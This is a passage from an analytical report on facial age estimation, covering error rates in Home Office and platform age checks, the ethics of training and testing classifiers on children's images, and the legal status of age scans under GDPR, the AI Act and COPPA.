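The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration reviewed 100 initial age decisions made by Home Office officers in 2023–24. According to Jha, local authorities later decided the ages of 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 (76%) were children. The error rate among all the people officers class as adults may be lower, because those who got a second assessment may have had the strongest cases.

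If officers had treated 60 of the 100 as adults, the error rate could be anywhere from 37%, if everyone without a later decision was an adult, to 88%, if they were all children. Local authorities can also be wrong, because without a birth record they too are judging an unknown age, though more carefully.

Charities' totals have a similar limitation. The News International reports that 755 children were wrongly classed as adults on arrival in 2025. This shows that the problem is large, but calculating an error rate would require the number of children who went through the process, including those whose cases no charity or local authority saw.

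Using the software could make errors even harder to measure. If a social worker sees the software's estimate before making the fuller assessment, the estimate may influence the result and make the two agree more often. An evaluator might mistake this agreement for accuracy.

Online, complaints reveal the opposite error, because adults whom a platform treats as teenagers have a reason to appeal, while teenagers who pass as adults have a reason not to report it. A platform could ask a random sample of people who passed for proof of age, but minors would probably be the most likely to refuse. The annual tests in the Meta settlement will therefore probably need volunteers with known birth dates, who may differ from ordinary users much as people in laboratory tests do.

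The Home Office could estimate the error rate more accurately by photographing young people who arrive with reliable documents, using the same cameras and conditions as for everyone else. Their journeys may have been easier than those of people without papers, so the estimate could still be too low, but it would at least be based on faces photographed at the border and known dates of birth.

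## The ethics of building and testing classifiers with children's images

Software that recognises children normally learns to do so from children's faces. To estimate the ages of twelve-year-olds well, developers need photographs of many twelve-year-olds with known ages, and testers need more to measure how often the software is wrong about them. Most of the public collections have no record that the children or their parents consented.

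Guest, Lievens and colleagues (2025) describe a paradox in *Facial Age Estimation: A Research Roadmap*. Under data protection law, developers should collect as little personal data as possible, but to estimate age accurately for every group, they need photographs of children, minorities and people with distinctive faces or medical conditions. These photographs can reveal a person's ethnicity or health, and if leaked, they could be used for impersonation and deepfakes.

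The dilemma also affects tools meant to protect children. Caetano and colleagues want to discourage the use of children's data, but the model they used to find and remove children's pictures was trained on such pictures. They acknowledge the contradiction and say they do not endorse training models this way.

### Where the faces come from

Researchers once paid volunteers for their pictures and had them sign consent forms. The web made it much faster to collect photographs of celebrities, and social media then added photographs of ordinary people, according to Biometric Update's *Report questions ethics of image collection for AI facial biometric training datasets*.

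Celebrity pages are still a common source. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of synthetic face datasets, describes CASIA-WebFace, whose compilers took 494,414 pictures of 10,575 people from the film site IMDb without asking the people pictured. AFAD, which was drawn from social profiles, includes more than 6,000 pictures of people aged 15 to 17. Other datasets come from photo-sharing sites. FFHQ, for example, contains 70,000 pictures from Flickr that were published under permissive licences. *Beyond Real Faces* calls this a significant step forward because the photographers had agreed to redistribution. However, a photographer can license a picture without the consent of the person in it, who may be a stranger's child.

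Some developers sought out pictures of children because their face recognition algorithms performed poorly on children. Biometric Update's *MegaFace facial recognition dataset origin raises privacy and liability concerns* reports that developers used photographs of children in the MegaFace collection to improve these algorithms.

People under arrest have even less choice. MORPH, one of the most widely used age datasets, consists mainly of mugshot-style pictures, and its youngest subjects are 16. *Special Database 18* (Keegan, 2023) describes a collection of old mugshots that NIST distributed to researchers for decades. The collection showed 1,573 people, including 175 minors, two of whom were 12. The FBI supplied the pictures in the 1990s and told NIST that everyone in them was dead. As far as NIST knew, nobody had notified the subjects or their families. After Keegan asked about the minors,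 NIST paused distribution and said it was telling recipients to delete those pictures, but it had to rely on them to do so.

NIST's age-estimation tests are safer in this respect, because developers never receive the photographs. NIST told Scientific American that photographs from other agencies go through human-subject, legal and privacy review before NIST receives them. Review is different from consent, though, and Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* reports academics' criticism that NIST's face recognition tests used pictures of exploited children and of visa applicants from Mexico without their consent. The age-estimation tests also use visa photographs from Mexico, and the results on those photographs are the best public evidence of how well software judges young children's ages.

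### Identifiable children in LAION-5B

An age estimator needs faces labelled with ages. Vision-language models first learn from huge numbers of captioned pictures that nobody has checked individually. The best-known collection is LAION-5B, a list of links to 5.85 billion images with their captions. Petrucci and colleagues note that the image generator Stable Diffusion depends on it. They add that LLaVA, the open model used in several of the studies above, builds on components derived from the same sources.

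In June 2024, the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 photographs of children from at least ten Brazilian states in LAION-5B. One picture's caption and embedded information named a two-year-old and her newborn sister and gave the hospital's location. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 photographs the following month. One caption gave the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool in Perth.

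Many of the pictures came from family blogs or school websites and did not appear in an ordinary web search. One was a still from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted" to keep it out of search results, but the people in it ended up in the dataset anyway.

In each investigation, Human Rights Watch reviewed fewer than 5,850 entries, or less than 0.0001% of the collection. The collection almost certainly contains many more identifiable children than Human Rights Watch found, but neither report describes a random sample, so nobody can estimate the total by scaling up its counts.

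LAION confirmed the findings and removed the pictures, which showed 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, according to Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024). Removal does not change models already trained on the pictures, and outsiders can't inspect companies' private datasets in the same way. LAION also argued that the best protection was to take the photographs off the web, and that children and their guardians were responsible for doing so. That is a lot to ask of parents who have never heard of the dataset, especially when a school or a hired photographer posted the picture.

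Human Rights Watch's gravest concern is sexual deepfakes. At least 85 Brazilian girls had reported that classmates made such images of them with AI tools. The classmates used photographs from the girls' social media profiles, so a girl could become a victim even if LAION-5B contained no photographs of her. But training on photographs of real children, such as those in the dataset, helps a generator produce realistic images of children. An age estimator that returns only a number can't generate images, but its training photographs can still leak or be used to train someone else's generator.

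### Training on adults only

One response is to leave children out of the training data. In May 2026, Petrucci and colleagues tested how well this works by training nine methods on images of people aged 18 to 59 from six datasets, then testing them on other adults and on minors. They chose the training settings using people aged 60 and over as a stand-in for children, since both groups lie outside the training ages. They also kept each identified person in only one part of the data, so a model couldn't benefit from having seen the same person at another age.

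The mean absolute error was 4.84 years for adults and 12.07 for minors. These are averages over the nine methods, with each dataset counting equally:

| Dataset | Minors' ages | Pictures of minors | MAE, adults | MAE, minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH | 16–17 | 3,335 | 3.05 | 3.56 |
| AFAD | 15–17 | 6,154 | 3.09 | 4.75 |
| CACD2000 | 16–17 | 3,242 | 6.25 | 13.20 |
| APPA-REAL | 0–17 | 1,127 | 3.82 | 15.32 |
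| AgeDB | 1–17 | 95 | 8.13 | 17.76 |
| UTKFace | 0–17 | 4,527 | 4.70 | 17.80 |

The models overestimated minors' ages. A model that answered 18 for every minor would be off by 9.5 years on average if their ages were spread evenly from 0 to 17, and never by more than 18 years. The models' average error was 17.8 years, so they must have placed many children well above 18.

This follows from how the methods learn. A classifier trained without ten-year-olds learns to give the age of 10 almost no probability. In ordinal ranking, the correct answer to "older than 10?" is yes for every training face, so the network can learn to answer yes for any face. Label distribution methods give some probability to neighbouring ages, but this barely extends below 18. Direct regression has no such built-in limit, but its error for minors was 11.97 years, about the same as the other methods'.

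Petrucci and colleagues attribute the better results on MORPH and AFAD to the ages of the minors, who were all 15 to 17 and so looked much like the youngest adults in the training data. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because they also give 16 as the minimum age in CACD2000, where the error was 13.2 years. Wrong labels may have contributed to that error, since a misdated picture of a thirty-year-old celebrity could be labelled 16.

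The MORPH result is the most encouraging for anyone who wants to use less of children's data. If 16- and 17-year-olds are the only minors likely to try to buy alcohol in a shop, a developer might need only adult faces and a buffer. But Petrucci and colleagues did not report missed-child rates, so this remains untested.

Their headline figure, a 46.4% loss of performance, understates the problem for children. It compares the error of ordinary models across all ages with the harmonic mean of the adult and minor errors, which gives more weight to the smaller number, here the adult error. The error for minors was about two and a half times as large. Comparing the error for minors with and without minors in the training data would be more useful, but the published baseline combines all ages.

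The term "adult-only" also applies only to the photographs with age labels. All nine methods started from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs that probably includes children. The test itself used 18,480 pictures of minors, which Petrucci and colleagues acknowledge as an ethical drawback. It would have been hard to do without these pictures, because the models' errors on adults were close to normal, and a developer who tested only on people aged 18 to 59 would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

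### Asking families for photographs

The most direct alternative is to ask parents for photographs of their children. Yoti has built part of its training collection this way, through a web portal, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti pitches biometric age estimation to regulate social media access*. Yoti's *Age Estimation White Paper* (2025) says the company collects its training data in accordance with European data protection law, and gives an MAE of 1.3 years for ages 6 to 12 and 1.1 years for ages 13 to 17. These figures come from the company's own tests, and its error for ages 13 to 16 on NIST's photographs was higher, at 1.88 years. Even so, an estimator whose developer collects children's photographs lawfully can be far more accurate on minors than the adult-only models.

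Few developers can afford this. The British government's *Age Assurance Data Access Study*, by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2026), concludes that consent is the only viable legal basis for collecting the faces, and that a parent or guardian must give it for a child under 13. One company looked into building a large, representative test set but gave up because it would cost several million pounds and not pay for itself within three to five years. Interviewees estimated that existing datasets of children contain tens or at most hundreds of subjects. They presumably did not mean scraped collections, since UTKFace alone has thousands of pictures of minors.

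A serious audit needs more than a few hundred children. Telling a missed-child rate of 2% from one of 6% takes about 370 seventeen-year-olds per group, so an audit of NIST's 12 groups would need more than 4,400 at that age alone. The shortage of test data has already delayed testing. In 2024, Biometric Update reported that Yoti would request an independent test on ages 6 to 17 as soon as the certifier had data collected with consent.

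Parental consent alone does not settle whether using a child's image is ethical. Researchers can also seek the child's assent, meaning the child's agreement, even where the law does not require it. *Responsible Data for Children* (Young, Campo and Verhulst, 2019), a set of principles developed with UNICEF, suggests involving children or their guardians in the design and review of a project. It also criticises click-through forms that take advantage of children's lack of agency. An eight-year-old can understand "we will use your picture to teach a computer to guess ages" but can hardly foresee who will own the company in ten years. Children should therefore be able to withdraw when they are older, although deleting a photograph does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

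Some children can't freely refuse to have their images collected. Biometric Update's *DHS biometrics collected from migrant kids could solve FRT training dataset shortfalls* reports that rights groups believe migrant children can't consent under the pressure of US border processing. The same objection applies to photographing young people who arrive in Britain with reliable documents, which is the best available way to measure the Home Office's error rate. Researchers could reduce the pressure by asking later, through someone with no role in the asylum decision, but the pictures would then not be taken in the conditions of arrival that make them valuable.

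### Synthetic children

A developer can also generate faces. Guest and colleagues see advantages in this because a generator can produce equal numbers of pictures for each age, sex and ethnicity, and can vary the lighting or cover part of the face on request. *SynthFaces* (2026) presents a large, balanced dataset of generated faces as a response to scraped collections that their owners had to withdraw, some of which included minors.

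Synthetic faces still depend on data from real people. The generator used in *SynthFaces* learned from numerical descriptions of real faces in existing datasets. *SynthFaces* therefore claims no formal privacy guarantee, and instead measures how far each generated face is from the nearest real one. *ChildDiffusion* (2024) generates children's faces with Stable Diffusion, whose training data came from LAION-5B, the collection in which Human Rights Watch found the photo of the preschool boys from Perth.

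Synthetic images of children thus raise the same consent problem as real ones, but less of the privacy problem. If a dataset of generated faces leaks, it exposes no particular child unless the generator has copied one. But making the faces still requires real children's pictures, and a generator good enough to train an age estimator will also interest people who want to make abuse images. A better approach is to start with people who have agreed to this use of their faces. *Beyond Real Faces* gives the example of DigiFace-1M, which was made from face scans taken with explicit consent.

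The synthetic faces may also look older or younger than their labelled ages. *Beyond Real Faces* reports that recognition software trained on synthetic data can match or beat software trained on CASIA-WebFace. But recognition training only requires labels for which pictures show the same invented person. Training an age estimator requires each person's age, and a generated child has only the age the generator was set to depict. If the generator was trained on few pictures of 17-year-old West African girls and makes them look 25, an estimator trained on its output may learn to judge 25-year-old West African women to be 17, and more pictures from the same generator would not correct the error.

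Guest and colleagues suggest combining synthetic and real data for training. They also question whether it is justifiable to test a system on images of children who don't exist when it could seriously affect real ones. Such a test could show whether lighting or pose affects the software's results, but it can't establish how many real children the software misses.

### Keeping the photographs in one place

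NIST's arrangement, in which software travels to the photographs, suggests a way to limit the damage. A public body could hold one well-protected collection for everyone, so that 20 companies don't each build their own. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered three versions:

- a test set of under-represented groups, especially children
- a test set that represents the whole population
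- a complete collection for both training and testing

The study estimates that the third would cost millions. According to the study, the market is unlikely to build any of them, but the benefits are also "not well evidenced". Some interviewees believed that larger and more varied datasets could make estimators fairer, while others warned that the gains might be marginal compared with the cost and complexity of collecting the data. The study adds that some inaccuracy may remain whatever the data, because of biological and technical limits. One vendor said its software did poorly on people with conditions such as Down syndrome, mainly because so few appeared in its training data. The case for a public collection seems strongest for people with such conditions.

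A secure test is probably the best place to start. It needs photographs of far fewer children than a training set does, and the photographs can stay on the tester's premises. The test can identify a bad estimator but can't improve it. Developers would still have to find training images elsewhere, and some already keep their sources secret. A public tester could require developers to disclose those sources before it accepts their estimators for testing.

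### Evidence other than a face

A classifier can use captions to find some images of children without being trained on their faces. In the test by Kireev and colleagues, a language model that read only the captions identified nearly a third of the child images that the face-based software missed, or 11.2% of all child images. Classifying all 10,000 captions cost 12 cents, compared with $12 for the face-based software.

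Captions can still be harmful. In LAION-5B, they often made children identifiable, so a company that sends captions to an outside service may be sending children's names and schools. Body shape is a less promising way to avoid children's data, because a model that judges age from bodies has to learn from pictures of children's bodies, which families may be less willing to provide than portraits.

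### Publishing a test set

Researchers who build a test set of children's pictures have to decide whether to share it. Sharing lets others check their results and build better detectors, but it gives everyone a ready-made collection of children's images. Kireev and colleagues' dataset has 1,675 such images. They published the web address, caption and label for each picture, but not the image file. They also published two hashes for each picture, short codes calculated from the image. One changes if the file changes at all, while the other stays similar after minor edits, so later users can check whether a download is still the picture the annotators labelled.

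Researchers publish only links so that people can take down their own pictures and keep them out of later downloads. But this means that researchers at different times will test on slightly different sets. Links also disappear quickly. When Kireev and colleagues downloaded Google's original collection, only about 68% of the pictures were still available.

LAION distributed links too, and that did little to protect the children whose pictures Human Rights Watch found in its data. Taking down a picture helps only if the family knows about the list, and it doesn't affect copies that others have already made. A list of links labelled "child" also makes it easier for people with bad intentions to find such pictures. Distributing links is safer than distributing files, but it protects children much less than keeping the pictures on a server to which developers submit their software. Such a server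 couldn't be used to test commercial services such as Rekognition, however, because the tester has to send the pictures to Amazon.

Kireev and colleagues consider the risk that someone could train an image generator on the children in their dataset. They think their small collection adds little to this risk because larger ones are already public, including one with 80,000 images. The argument is reasonable for a single dataset, but other researchers can make it too, and each new dataset adds to the images available for misuse. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the dataset's main advantage, which is that it contains kinds of pictures the others lack, such as those of children whose faces are hidden.

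The other risk is that better detectors will help people assemble larger collections of children's images. Kireev and colleagues accept this possibility but judge that the benefits outweigh it, because criminals may already have such collections and can sort pictures by hand. Caetano and colleagues' method for removing children's images carries the same risk, because someone could keep the pictures it flags and discard the rest. This takes little programming skill, since the method consists of asking a public model a question. Withholding the code would therefore achieve little, but without a list of confirmed children's pictures, an abuser would at least have to check the flagged ones.

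### Whether to use children's data at all

The case for avoiding children's data is that children bear the risk but can't judge what might happen to a photograph over a lifetime. Young and colleagues point out that nobody can predict how data collected in childhood might be used. Their principles say that nobody should collect children's data without a clearly stated benefit to children. They allow re-use only if it has a legal basis and fits both the original purpose and the consent given at the time. Celebrity pages, profile pictures and mugshots all seem to fail the conditions for re-use. Petrucci and colleagues cite the principles to support avoiding children's data in many situations.

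The principles do not amount to a ban, however. Young and colleagues also warn against "missed uses", in which an organisation does not use data that could have helped children, and so fails to deliver a service or identify a vulnerable group. The main reply to the case for avoidance is similar. Errors fall on the children whom developers leave out, whether they exclude all children, as in the adult-only experiment, or include only those who are easiest to photograph. Caetano and colleagues also warn that removing children from general datasets could harm legitimate uses that need accurate representations of them.

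The argument that developers need children's faces to treat children fairly is strong when a system will be used however accurate it is. But leaving children out of the training data harms nobody until someone uses the software on children, and people can also choose not to use a bad estimator. A developer who makes this argument should first have to show that children need the system. That is easier to show for a system that finds abuse images than for one that tailors advertisements.

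Even where the need is clear, "missed use" is a weak defence of scraped pictures, because Young and colleagues limit it to uses that are appropriate and legitimate. It supports funding proper collection, but it doesn't remove the unfairness that the children who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. If developers train an estimator on a photograph of a six-year-old girl, she will be an adult long before most of the children it protects turn six, and a leak of the dataset would still expose her face.

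## The ethics of labelling people as minors without asking them

Someone who takes an online age check at least knows about it, but researchers who scan public posts, and companies that filter datasets, label people as minors or adults without telling them.

Suppose a university team wants to know how often children appear in public posts on a social network. It collects 500,000 images, runs age-estimation software on them and publishes the share that shows a child. The team could defend its decision not to ask anyone with four premises:

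- Publishing children's pictures can do them serious harm, and nobody knows how common it is.
- Reviewing the images by hand would expose the children to more strangers.
- The team will publish only totals.
- It will not identify anyone.

### Testing the case for a scan

The severity of the harm depends on what the team counts. Sexualised images of children harm them directly, but a picture of a toddler at a birthday party may not. In a survey of 2,900 Spanish children aged 9 to 17, which Schirmer and colleagues cite, about 4% reported bad outcomes from what their parents had posted, such as hurtful comments, and 12% had asked their parents to take something down. These findings are a good reason to study the subject, but the team should also be able to say what its count would change, such as a platform's default privacy settings.

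Using software instead of hand review spares fewer children from being looked at than it might seem, because a careful study has people check the software on a sample. In the worked example for the Instagram collection that Caetano and colleagues scanned, labelling 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged images meant looking at 610 pictures of children. A random sample of 2,000 would have contained only about 200, but its estimate would have been less precise. To match the scan's precision without software, people would have to look at about 7,100 random images, about 710 of them showing children. The scan therefore spares about 100 children from being looked at, and only if the study needs the extra precision.

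A team that publishes only totals can still create a list of children. The software has to label each image before anyone can count the labels, and each label is new information about a person. A mother who posts a holiday picture of her son has shown him to strangers, but she hasn't put him in a searchable file of children. Even if the team never publishes this file, someone could steal it or a court could demand it. The team could instead keep a running count and discard each label, but it would have to draw a sample during the scan so that someone could measure the errors afterwards.

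Labelling a face as a child's can be a step towards identifying the child. In *Children Seen But Not Heard*, Minkus, Liu and Ross (2015) ran age-estimation software on 26,602 public photographs from the Facebook accounts of 2,383 adults in one American city. The software flagged 2,251 photographs as showing a child aged seven or under, and 807 accounts had at least one. Comments gave a child's first name on 365 of these accounts and a birth date on 50. With public records, the researchers could also work out families' addresses.

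Minkus and colleagues published no real names, limited the number of accounts and argued that parents benefit from knowing about the danger. This is a reasonable defence, but the researchers still had to assemble the kind of profile they were warning about. A promise not to identify anyone covers only the team's own behaviour, and someone else may still be able to identify people from the data.

Even careful researchers can expose children. Schirmer and colleagues withheld account names, links and pictures, and checked that nobody could use a search engine to trace the comments they quoted. But to find out whether strangers were misusing the children's images by copying the TikTok videos to other websites, they submitted a screenshot of a child from each account to Bing's image search, which sent the children's faces to another company.

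### Whose consent?

Even though the posts are public, the people who shared them may expect strangers to look at a picture without expecting software to estimate the age of everyone in it. *Expectations for age assurance and data protection compliance*, guidance on age checks from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, requires organisations to use personal information only in ways that people would reasonably expect and that do not have an unjustified adverse effect on them.

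Some parents post pictures publicly while trying to keep their children unrecognisable. In *Depictions of Babies and Toddlers in Monetized Social Media Profiles*, Dreyer, Lampert and colleagues (2026) studied commercial German-language accounts that show children aged five or under. According to heise online's *Family Influencing*, most of the parents apparently tried to hide their children's identities with camera angles, overlays or pixelation. The children were still identifiable in about a third of the posts. These parents agreed to show something of their child, but that is weak evidence that they agreed to any analysis of whatever remained visible.

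A parent's decision is also different from the child's. Schirmer and colleagues cite a survey of 1,460 Czech and Spanish parents in which about 80% had published pictures of their child and only 20% had obtained the child's consent. Under the ICO's guidance, data rights belong to the child even if the child is too young to understand them. A parent may exercise those rights only if the child agrees, doesn't understand them well enough, or would clearly benefit. Scottish law presumes that a child of 12 understands them well enough.

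Asking everyone would also create problems. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* describes a circular problem in European law. A service that checks ages may need a parent's consent to process a child's data, but it doesn't know whether the person is a child until it has done the check. To ask, the university team would have to identify each family and then tell them that software had flagged their child. Many parents would find this more alarming than the count. If the team studied only families who volunteered, it would probably miss the least cautious ones.

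If a small random sample can't answer the question, the difficulty of asking people seems a good enough excuse for labelling them without asking, as long as the team only produces a count and keeps nothing about any individual. But it is a poor excuse for keeping a file of labelled children, because the team could avoid keeping one without contacting anyone.

### The two errors by purpose

The software will label some children as adults and some adults as children. Which error is worse depends on what happens next.

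| Purpose | A child classed as an adult | An adult classed as a child |
|---|---|---|
| Removing children from training data | The child's picture stays in | The dataset loses a usable picture |
| Keeping children off an adult site | The child gets in | The adult must show a document or stay out |
| Keeping adults out of a children's chat room | The child is shut out | The adult gets in |
| Searching for abuse images | Investigators may overlook a victim | Lawful pictures of an adult may lead to an accusation |
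| Counting children | The total is too low | The total is too high |

Classing an adult as a child could let that adult into a children's chat room, and the ICO lists this among the errors that put children at risk. People often overlook the risk because they treat this as the safe mistake.

A simple formula shows how the cut-off depends on these consequences. Suppose the software gives a probability that a person is a minor. To keep the expected harm as low as possible, the operator should flag the person if

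probability > harm of a false alarm / (harm of a missed child + harm of a false alarm)

If missing a child is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a minor. The threshold rises to 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and to 75% if a false alarm is three times as bad as missing a child. The software gave the sixteen-year-old at the sports day a 60% chance of being under 18, so an operator would flag her at the first two thresholds but not at the third.

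A threshold of 50% implies that mistaking a child for an adult is as bad as mistaking an adult for a child. Kireev and colleagues used this threshold when they told annotators to choose "child" if that was more likely than not. This is a sensible rule for labelling a test set, but a police unit looking for victims would want a much lower threshold.

Choosing the cut-off with the best overall score doesn't avoid the problem either. Nowak compared two settings of his child-labour detector on 58 hand-labelled pieces of evidence. The first found 83% of the children, and 64% of its flags were correct. The second found 60%, and 90% of its flags were correct. F1, a common score that combines these two figures, was 0.72 for both. For every 100 children, the first setting would find 23 more than the second and wrongly flag about 40 more people. The first is better only if missing a child is at least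 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

Nowak argues that the child-protection organisation should make this choice, because the developers have no special authority to decide which error is worse. He also says that a false alarm only creates the work of checking it. That is too optimistic, since his reviewers couldn't judge ages from the pictures. A nineteen-year-old farm worker whom the system classifies as a child could lose a job, so workers should have a say too.

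### When errors differ between groups

Suppose two communities each post 10,000 images, 1,000 of which show a child. The software catches 90% of the child images from one community and 70% from the other, with no false alarms, so it finds 900 and 700, or 1,600 in all. Dividing by the average catch rate of 80% gives the correct total of 2,000. But applying the same correction to each community gives 1,125 and 875, and a reader would wrongly conclude that one community posts far fewer pictures of children.

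The researcher can fix the comparison by measuring the catch rate separately for each community. But if the software is also used to remove children's pictures from a dataset, this correction doesn't help the children whose pictures it misses. The dataset would still contain 300 pictures of children from one community and 100 from the other.

Unequal error rates aren't always unfair. Software will miss more seventeen-year-olds than five-year-olds because seventeen-year-olds look more like adults. Giving two seventeen-year-olds different protection because of their sex or ancestry is much harder to justify. Separate cut-offs by sex and ancestry could reduce the difference, but the software would then have to infer both. The EU's AI Act prohibits most systems that infer an individual's race from biometric data, so this remedy may be illegal in the EU as well as intrusive.

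### Whether to read age from a face at all

Critics of automated gender classification object to its error rate, but also to the way it assigns everyone to one of two categories by appearance, when a person's gender may fit neither category or may not be visible. Bouchaud's report on Grok inferred users' gender from their profile pictures and first names. Bouchaud acknowledges in a footnote that the models treat gender as binary and ignore the diversity of gender identities, but the report has no similar warning about apparent age.

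There is some justification for treating age estimation differently from claims to read someone's character from their face. A birth certificate can prove an age estimate wrong. Age estimation also has a much better basis, because faces change with age for well-understood biological reasons.

But a record of someone's age also strengthens the case against guessing it. If someone's age matters enough to act on, the operator should usually let them prove it. People whose faces are scanned in public posts can't do this because they don't know they have been labelled, and some people, including many asylum seekers, have no record to show. Part of the objection to gender classification also applies to age. Software that labels by appearance enforces an idea of what a child looks like, which disadvantages children who don't fit it.

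The ICO advises recording an age estimate as an estimate, not as a fact. A research dataset would follow this advice by recording "apparent age 16, estimated by software" instead of "yes" in a column headed "minor". This wording won't prevent every misuse, but later users will be able to see that nobody checked a birth date.

Some objections would remain even if the estimates were perfect. The Open Rights Group (2022), a British digital-rights organisation, discussed age estimation alongside systems that sort people by gender or race. It worried that the government's involvement in a trial of age estimation for alcohol sales in British supermarkets could lead to mass surveillance. More accurate software might encourage wider use.

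Microsoft's decision to withdraw its age-inference tool in 2022 shows how differently companies and regulators saw the issue then. Fortune (2022) reported that, after a two-year review, the company said it would retire tools that inferred emotions and attributes such as age and gender. Some of its reasons, such as the lack of an agreed definition, applied only to emotions. But Microsoft also warned that open access to tools that predict sensitive attributes creates many opportunities for misuse, and this applies to age as much as to gender.

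Biometric Update reports that by March 2026 the ICO was telling platforms it expected them to enforce minimum ages with current methods, such as facial age estimation. The misuse that Microsoft worried about is still possible, but regulators now also worry about what happens to children if nobody checks their ages. Withdrawing one company's tool would achieve less today, since anyone can ask a general vision-language model how old a person looks.

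### What research ethics guidance asks

University review boards may not review studies that scan public posts. US federal rules define research on human subjects as involving contact with living people or identifiable private information about them, so a board may decide that public images fall outside its remit. Schirmer and colleagues note that their data were public and that they did no direct research with human subjects. Such a study can still create sensitive information about thousands of children.

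In its guidelines, the Association of Internet Researchers asks researchers to reconsider ethical questions at each stage of a project, and holds that the duty to protect people grows with their vulnerability. By that standard, a toddler in a public post deserves more protection than a politician in one. In its guidance on AI and children, UNICEF asks organisations to protect children's data and to involve children in designing the systems that affect them. Nowak lists this guidance among the frameworks behind his safeguards.

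None of this guidance gives a formula for deciding whether to go ahead. In a useful review, the team would explain why a small sample isn't enough, who will see the images, when it will delete the labels and what it will do if it finds evidence of abuse.

### When a face scan counts as biometric data

Laws on biometric data apply different criteria to the same scan. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, compares the main laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

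| Law | Question | Answer for an age scan |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 4, which defines biometric data | Could the processed data identify a person uniquely? | Disputed |
| GDPR, Article 9, which adds stricter protection | Is the purpose to identify a person uniquely? | No, according to the ICO |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Did someone scan the geometry of a face? | Often yes, though courts differ |
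| EU AI Act, on biometric categorisation | Does the system use biometric data to put people in categories, such as age groups? | Yes, if the scan produces biometric data |

The dispute about Article 4 came up while the ICO was working with Yoti on its age estimator, and they added the question to their plan (ICO, 2022). The ICO concluded that Article 9 did not apply but, as Marshalkin points out, left the Article 4 question open.

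An age estimator turns a face into a long list of numbers before it produces an age, and these numbers might also reveal who the person is. Marshalkin tested this on 14 models, including age estimators and, for comparison, a face recognition system. He checked whether each model's numbers could be used to match two photographs of the same person. The US standard for identity checks allows one false match in 10,000 comparisons. Even when he allowed one in 100, the age estimators fell far short of what the standards require. He then trained an extra component to extract identity from the same numbers, but it still did poorly on the harder tests.

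Marshalkin discloses that he works for Sumsub, which sells age estimation. His results are good evidence on the Article 4 question, but they matter less for the other laws. The AI Act's definition of biometric data doesn't mention identification. He reports that courts have applied the Illinois law, under which damages run from $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, to any extraction of face geometry, whatever its purpose. But in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law doesn't cover face data that can't identify anyone.

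The results also don't cover every tool that researchers use. Bouchaud used the same Gemini model to estimate ages and to look for recognisable public figures, and the report identifies more than 350 well-known people in the images. Researchers who use such a model can't assume it estimates age without identifying anyone.

The debate about biometrics may matter little to the university team, because a child's picture stored with a link to the family's account is personal data under the GDPR whether or not the software creates biometric data. The regulation's allowances for research mean that a team need not notify each person if this would take disproportionate effort, but it must protect them in other ways, such as by publishing information about the project.

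The AI Act requires those who use a biometric categorisation system to inform the people exposed to it, and some systems may also have to meet the Act's stricter rules for high-risk AI. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but the exemption may not cover a researcher who uses a commercial product to analyse public posts.

The main children's privacy law in the United States, COPPA, requires commercial online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. As in Europe, a service may need to collect a child's data to discover that it needed consent. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission said that, under certain conditions, it would not enforce the rule against services that collect such data solely to determine age, PPC Land reports. COPPA gives little protection against the university's scan, since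 it covers what businesses collect from children, not what parents post about them.

### If a scan finds suspected abuse

Creating, possessing or sharing CSAM is illegal in most countries, as Kireev and colleagues note, and good intentions may not protect a researcher who downloads it. Before a team scans public images, it should therefore know which hotline or police unit to contact and whether local law allows it to keep anything as evidence. Nobody should send a suspicious image to a colleague for a second opinion. Schirmer and colleagues were prepared to report illegal material but found none. Bouchaud documented the Grok-generated images of apparent children but declined to publish them.

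US law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it, but it doesn't require them to search for it.

Researchers can search for known abuse images without estimating anyone's age. Caetano and colleagues describe a study that found hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B. One of its methods compared image hashes with those of already identified material, and outside organisations verified new candidates. Hash matching alone can't find new images, but it avoids the risk of mistaking a young-looking adult for a child.

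An age estimate alone is a poor basis for an accusation. In the Czech and Spanish survey, 20% of parents admitted posting pictures in which their child was partially exposed. Many of these were probably ordinary beach or bath photographs, but software that detects a child and bare skin could flag them all. A trained reviewer should look at a flagged picture before anyone contacts the family.

### Safeguards and their limits

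Processing images locally and deleting them immediately reduces the risk of a leak, but it doesn't justify a scan. Some French tobacconists installed cameras that estimated customers' ages and showed a green or red light. The cameras supposedly kept no images and sent none to outside servers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). France's data protection authority, CNIL, still judged them "neither necessary nor proportionate", ActuIA reports, because the estimate could be wrong and the law required shopkeepers to check identity documents even after a green light. The university team faces a similar question of necessity if 2,000 randomly chosen images would be enough.

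Researchers can often process images locally without missing more children. LLaVA-7B, which a university can run on its own computers, detected more images of children than Amazon's service did. Using it would also avoid sending half a million family pictures to a technology company.

Deleting faces makes mistakes harder to correct. An auditor or someone challenging a label may need the picture on which the software based it. Nowak's system analysed video on the farm but sent the best picture of each flagged person to the case-management system for reviewers to examine. Keeping such pictures for a short, fixed period seems a fair compromise when the label has consequences. Researchers who are only counting people have less reason to keep faces once they have checked their errors.

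Totals can also reveal more than the team intends. A table by town and type of account may have a cell with only one family in it, so the team should combine or withhold small counts. Even large totals can stigmatise a group, especially if the software is less accurate for its members.

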